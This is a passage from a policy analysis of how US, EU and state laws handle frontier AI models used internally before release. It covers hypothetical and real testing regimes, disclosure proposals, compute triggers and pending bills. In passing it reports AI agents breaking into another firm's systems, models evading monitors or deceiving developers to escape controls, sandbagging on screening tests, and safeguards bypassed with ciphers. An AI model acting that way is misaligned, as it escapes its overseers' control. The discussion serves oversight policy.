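Cedar is in use for 273 days, and the public may never learn that it existed. The summaries are confidential, and no state requires a transparency report on it. The EU might not learn much about it either. Charnock and colleagues note that the Code calls for an account of how a model has been used to develop other models, but that account belongs in Cedar's own report, which Marrable will not write if the Act doesn't cover Cedar. Damson's report must describe plans to use other models to improve Damson, but Marrable could truthfully omit a model it was about to retire.

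Anthropic has adopted its own rule for models like Cedar. It will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026). If Marrable did the same and counted from 1 January, its staff could start using Cedar to work on Damson on 15 January. None of the laws considered here requires such a wait.

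### The cases compared

In the table below, "release" includes a limited release to partners. The state entries assume that each model took more than 10^26 operations to train, which is known only for Cedar. New York's duties start in January 2027.

| Regime | Mythos Preview | OpenAI's mathematics model | Claude lattice models | SSI's models | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and UK government testing, including the 30-day window | No duty: voluntary | No duty: voluntary | No duty: voluntary | No duty: voluntary | No duty: voluntary |
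| US export controls | No duty: June order lifted | No duty: no known licence order | No duty: no known licence order | No duty: no known licence order | No duty: no licence order |
| State transparency report | Duty begins at release: partners are third parties | Duty begins at release: papers give no access | Duty begins at release: reviewers saw only results | Duty begins at release: first outside user | No duty: never has an outside user |
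| State duties for internal use | Duty can be met unreleased: staff used it widely | Unclear: may count as testing | Unclear: may count as testing | No duty: too little revenue | Duty can be met unreleased: summaries are confidential |
| EU AI Act | Duty begins at release: if a partner received it in the EU | Unclear: link to public models unknown | Unclear: link to public models unknown | Unclear: no definite launch plan | Unclear: lawyers dispute internal use |
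| China's Interim Measures | No duty: no public service there | No duty: no public service there | No duty: no public service there | No duty: no public service there | No duty: no public service there |

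## Should testing come before internal use?

Marrable's Cedar was in use for eight months before the federal 30-day window opened for its successor. Supporters of earlier testing want officials to examine a model like Cedar before staff start relying on it. Their argument has four premises:

1. A model can cause serious harm before its developer releases it.
2. Outsiders cannot see how a company uses its models internally.
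3. Developers' own checks are not enough.
4. A government test before internal use would help.

The evidence about harm and visibility is fairly strong. Most of the serious objections concern whether a government test would help.

### Harm before release

An unreleased model can be worth more to a thief than anything its developer sells. Kwon and Casper list the protections such a model needs, including computers isolated from the internet, monitoring of staff and checks on suppliers' technology. These cost money and slow development, so a company racing its competitors has a reason to settle for weaker protection.

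Staff can also misuse a model. Customers reach it through a limited interface, but employees may be able to rewrite its standing instructions or connect it to other systems. An employee could give it a harmful goal deliberately, or accidentally through a badly written instruction.

A model can also do damage that nobody intended. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing an evaluation broke into another company's systems.

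Using models to build other models adds further dangers. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model with harmful goals, or one tampered with by an attacker, could distort safety research, plant weaknesses in code or corrupt its successor's training data. Stix and colleagues worry about models that secretly pursue goals their developers did not intend, and about a company gaining power too quickly for governments to notice. These scenarios are hypothetical.

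The speed-up in research is better documented. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably explained most of the change. Faster research leaves less time to find a flaw before it carries over to the next model, though the speed isn't harmful in itself.

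The main objection to testing before internal use is that internal users are employees, whom the company knows and can discipline. A model that could help a stranger build a weapon is much less dangerous while only vetted staff can use it. This is a good reason to test for different things at different stages. The most important question before internal use is whether a model evades monitoring or exceeds its permissions.

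It may also be a mistake to focus on secrecy. Charnock and colleagues define an internally deployed model by its "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure. Their definition includes models the public can also use. On this view, a company should check a model before letting it change training code, even if the same model has been on sale for months.

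### What outsiders can see

Kwon and Casper examined the EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice, the California and New York laws, and the proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. They found three gaps in how these texts deal with internal use: unclear scope, assessments that quickly go out of date, and regulators' lack of information.

The scope is unclear because the texts are written as if a company develops a model first and deploys it later, but a model that helps build its successor is doing real work while still part of a research project. This overlap led to the disputes over "extensive" use in California and "putting into service" in the EU.

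Assessments go out of date because internal models keep changing. Customers want a public product to stay stable, but a company can retrain an internal model every day and make several variants of it. In Kwon and Casper's example, a company assesses a model in January and makes small changes throughout February. By March the model may have very different abilities, yet the company can judge each change too minor to disclose. The EU Code comes closer to solving this because it ties new assessments to material changes, such as giving a model more tools, though the developer still decides which changes are material.

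The lack of information is probably the most serious gap, because regulators need to know a model's computing power, abilities and uses to find out whether a law applies at all. They often can't demand those facts until they have shown that the law covers the company. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where inspectors work on site, and with medicine, where companies submit plans for trials before running them. The comparison is slightly unfair to AI regulators, since a reactor is much harder to hide than a model.

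Charnock and colleagues propose to close part of this gap with disclosure. They list 15 questions for developers to answer, in four categories:

| Category | Examples of what to disclose | Main benefit | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones; the share of internal computing they use | Shows how fast AI research is advancing | Reveals strategy and could make rivals speed up |
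| Usage | Tasks; how long models work without human direction | Shows how much damage an error could do | Reveals methods and may bring bad publicity |
| Safety mitigations | Monitoring; attempts to defeat it; results of misalignment tests | Assures outsiders that the safeguards are adequate | Could help an attacker or a model evade the safeguards |
| Governance | Forbidden uses; who has access; planned responses to bad behaviour | Shows whether the company can manage problems | Companies may avoid examining themselves closely |

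They propose handling most of the risks by publishing summaries and giving the details only to regulators and trusted evaluators. They name four priorities for companies that find the full list too burdensome: the behaviour a company monitors for and how it would respond, how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones, the safeguards it uses, and the share of changes to its training systems that a human expert reviews.

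One proposal is for companies to report after any significant change in internal use, or every 90 days if that comes sooner. This would reveal more than reports issued with each new product, because a company may use a model for months on work unconnected with any release. It would also reveal more than the states' quarterly summaries, at least if companies were honest about which changes are significant.

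Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders would struggle to verify the reports, but they think developers have little incentive to mislead, since a written record could later count against them. That seems optimistic, because a false report about a secret model harms the company only if somebody finds out.

### Developers' own checks

Developers do test models before internal use. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic spent 24 hours stress-testing the alignment of Claude Mythos Preview before it let staff use the model widely. No known law required this. But 24 hours is a short time to look for problems in a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release publicly.

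Outsiders who got more time found things that developers had missed. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Government testers have also found ways past unreleased safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI, for example by hiding requests in ciphers, and the companies used the results to strengthen the safeguards.

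These cases are good evidence that outside testing adds something, but weaker evidence for a legal duty, because the companies invited the testers in.

Advocates of mandatory testing argue that voluntary invitations to test aren't reliable enough. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than a dozen other groups asked Senate leaders for mandatory, independent audits and for more examination of models before internal and external deployment. They wrote that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. OpenAI's failure to tell Brussels about its incident in May supports their case.

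### Whether a government test would help

Testing before internal use could be a very large burden. Suppose Marrable gives its staff a new version of an internal model every week, and officials take 30 days to test each one. Every version would reach staff a month late, and by then Marrable would have built four newer ones. Five companies working at this pace would need 260 tests a year, whereas CAISI had completed just over 40 in total by May 2026.

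Officials could test only the versions that mark a large step up in ability or access, but they would still need the capacity to do so. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) discusses a proposal for mandatory CAISI evaluations before release that would let a developer go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The paper concludes that the requirement would have force only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. Dropping the deadline would strengthen the requirement, but a staff shortage at CAISI could then stall a company's research.

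The institute also argues that government officials might test models faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors would, since there are only about five frontier developers to examine.

Leaks are another concern, because testers would need access to some of the industry's most valuable secrets. Kwon and Casper think secure facilities, expert staff and confidentiality rules could manage the problem, as they have in other industries, although such arrangements are complex to set up.

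It is also hard to say when a test should take place, because internal use often begins gradually. A broad rule would burden ordinary research, but under a narrow one, a company could avoid testing by calling real work an experiment.

A rule on internal use could therefore make companies more secretive about what their models do. But a rule that applies only at release also encourages secrecy, because it gives companies a reason to keep their best models internal. Stix and colleagues expect that companies may cut back public releases anyway, since using their best models internally could give them a growing lead in research.

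Another objection is that officials could abuse the power. Marcus quotes Deana El-Mallawany, the lead lawyer in the suit over the White House framework, who calls secret review "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse". The risk of abuse would be greater with a secret test before internal use than with one before release, because officials would gain influence over a company's research as well as its products.

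The objections are strong against testing every internal version, but weaker against testing a few models at a well-chosen point, such as before a developer lets a model change the code that trains its successor.

### Choosing a trigger

Training compute is the easiest trigger to apply early. Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Executive Office of the President, 2023), directed the Commerce Department to require ongoing reports from developers of certain powerful models. Developers had to report their current and planned training, who held the model weights, how they protected those weights, and the results of their own safety tests. Until Commerce set its own criteria, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

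This rule would have covered Larkfield before it finished training, whether or not it planned a release or had any revenue. But the rule only required it to report information, so Larkfield could have kept using its model after reporting a bad test result.

The order also required reports on large computing clusters, including their location. The interim threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second, for machines in one data centre with fast connections between them. At that speed, a cluster would take about 11.6 days to perform 10^26 operations. A list of such clusters would have shown officials where someone could train a frontier model and helped them work out whom to ask. The requirement ended when Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

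A trigger based on compute misses efficient models, as Jared Kaplan's account of Anthropic's 2026 models makes clear. A trigger based on measured capability would catch them. Kwon and Casper suggest starting an assessment when a model shows sophisticated deception, for example, or advanced abilities in biology. But someone would have to test the model first to find out whether it has those capabilities. Developers could run a quick screening themselves and call in officials if the model crossed a threshold, but they could also train a model to do badly on the screening.

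A trigger could instead depend on how much a company uses a model. Kwon and Casper mention a limit on the total computing power a model uses while working. Suppose the limit is 100,000 hours of work by AI agents. If ten Marrable researchers each ran 500 agents around the clock, they would reach it in 20 hours. If 2,000 programmers each ran one agent for four hours a day, they would reach it on the thirteenth working day. A rule based on the number of staff would not have covered the researchers' trial.

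Such a limit is hard to dispute once someone has measured the use, but it doesn't track risk very well. A model that summarises meetings for 100,000 hours is less dangerous than one that spends an hour with permission to alter a training run. Kwon and Casper's other option is to look at whether the company relies on the model's work, whether the model has access to sensitive systems, and whether it runs with reduced safeguards. That tracks risk better, but officials would depend on the company to describe the work honestly.

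The triggers could be combined, so that developers must notify officials of any model above a compute threshold, and a change in the model's access requires a test. Notification takes little effort, so it matters less if the threshold covers some harmless models. The threshold would still have to be low enough to cover efficient models, which use less compute.

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

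Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill in September 2025 that would create a federal programme to evaluate advanced AI for dangers such as scheming and loss of control.

Developers would have to take part if they built an advanced system "for use in interstate or foreign commerce". Kwon and Casper think this arguably includes a company that uses a model only to automate its own research. Larkfield might therefore have to give the Energy Department its code, training data and weights on request. But the bill's ban applies only to models that leave the developer's custody, so it could not stop Larkfield from using the model internally, even if the company broke the law by refusing to take part.

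Kwon and Casper list several possible remedies, including barring a company from releasing any product until it has met the requirements for its internal models. This would put pressure on Marrable, which wants to sell Damson, but not on Larkfield, which sells nothing. Larkfield would respond more to a fine, or to personal liability for executives who lied about internal models.

Hawley and Blumenthal were still pressing for a vote a year later. They wrote to congressional leaders that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act before the election, and Trump dismissed fears of an AI takeover as a hoax.

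### The bills of late 2026

Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Since then, lawmakers have proposed two stronger bills and revised a third. The table compares them with an older draft, the Great American AI Act:

| Proposal | Who would examine models | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Tests before internal or external deployment, against government standards |
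| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
| Great American AI Act, draft | Licensed independent auditors | Audits twice a year and a published safety framework |

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the four that would clearly require a government test before internal use. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of it on 19 November. It would create civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, and would leave states free to adopt stronger rules (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

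A discussion draft followed within two weeks. Hashim and colleagues report that it would let the commerce secretary block a release and would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against others. Under the draft, CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gain abilities, require a set level of human oversight, and in effect ban fully automated AI research. A developer like Marrable could then face both a test and limits on how it used Cedar.

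The delay is a serious weakness. The emergency powers would start almost at once, but most of the other measures would start 18 months later. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, those measures would apply from 1 September 2028, eleven months after Marrable would have retired Cedar.

Senator Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to his news release on Targeted News Service. Its approval requirement applies to release, so the act would do less about models that developers only use internally.

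Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with four cosponsors from both parties, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. They took its core from the Great American AI Act. Trahan has since revised their bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

That draft would address internal use without requiring a test. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that large developers would have to cover decisions about internal use in their published frameworks. The draft's definition of a critical safety incident wouldn't require actual harm, but unlike California's law, it would leave out models that deceive their developers to escape controls. According to *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, another LessWrong post, the draft would also bar states for three years from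 enforcing laws on AI development. If it replaced the state laws, officials could therefore know less about internal models in some respects.

Lawmakers have tried several other approaches. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a July bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the commerce committee, published a framework that includes a role for the federal government in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

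Senators from both parties also discussed a "duty of care". Under it, the commerce secretary could have asked developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) adds that the draft would have overridden state AI laws. The talks had stalled by the end of September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

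Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which leaked in October. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now.

Any bill that Congress doesn't pass by early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control both houses, which improves the prospects for the stronger bills. But Trump could veto them, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house.

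### Evaluators inside the companies

Some developers already let outside evaluators work inside their companies. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published that November, describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which works within an agreed scope.

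This approach avoids some of the problems with a government test. Evaluators who are always present don't need to identify when internal use begins, and they can follow a model as it changes. The company doesn't have to pause its research while it waits for a result. Companies had already given METR this much access. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models for a joint report on the risks of internal use.

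The evaluators are fairly independent in what they conclude. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, and in November METR criticised Anthropic's August risk report for understating how much AI was speeding up the company's research. OpenAI's assessors can also publish independently.

The companies have more control over what the public sees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, while OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. In METR's November assessment of the speed-up, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but readers have to trust METR's conclusions without seeing much of the supporting evidence.

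Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. The two groups have similar access, but bank examiners are government officials, and a bank can't refuse them. METR works at Anthropic by agreement and has no legal power to stop the company from using a model. It also works at OpenAI, so a mistake in its methods could affect the oversight of two leading developers.

Embedded evaluators can therefore examine a model about as well as a government test would, and possibly better, since they can stay for months. But they are a poor substitute for a legal duty. If METR found that Cedar was evading its monitors, it could warn Marrable and perhaps the public, but Marrable would decide whether to stop using it. The SAFE AI Act would also place evaluators permanently inside the company, but they would be government staff and their presence would be compulsory. Until a law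 like that takes effect, evaluators can examine Larkfield's model only if Larkfield lets them.
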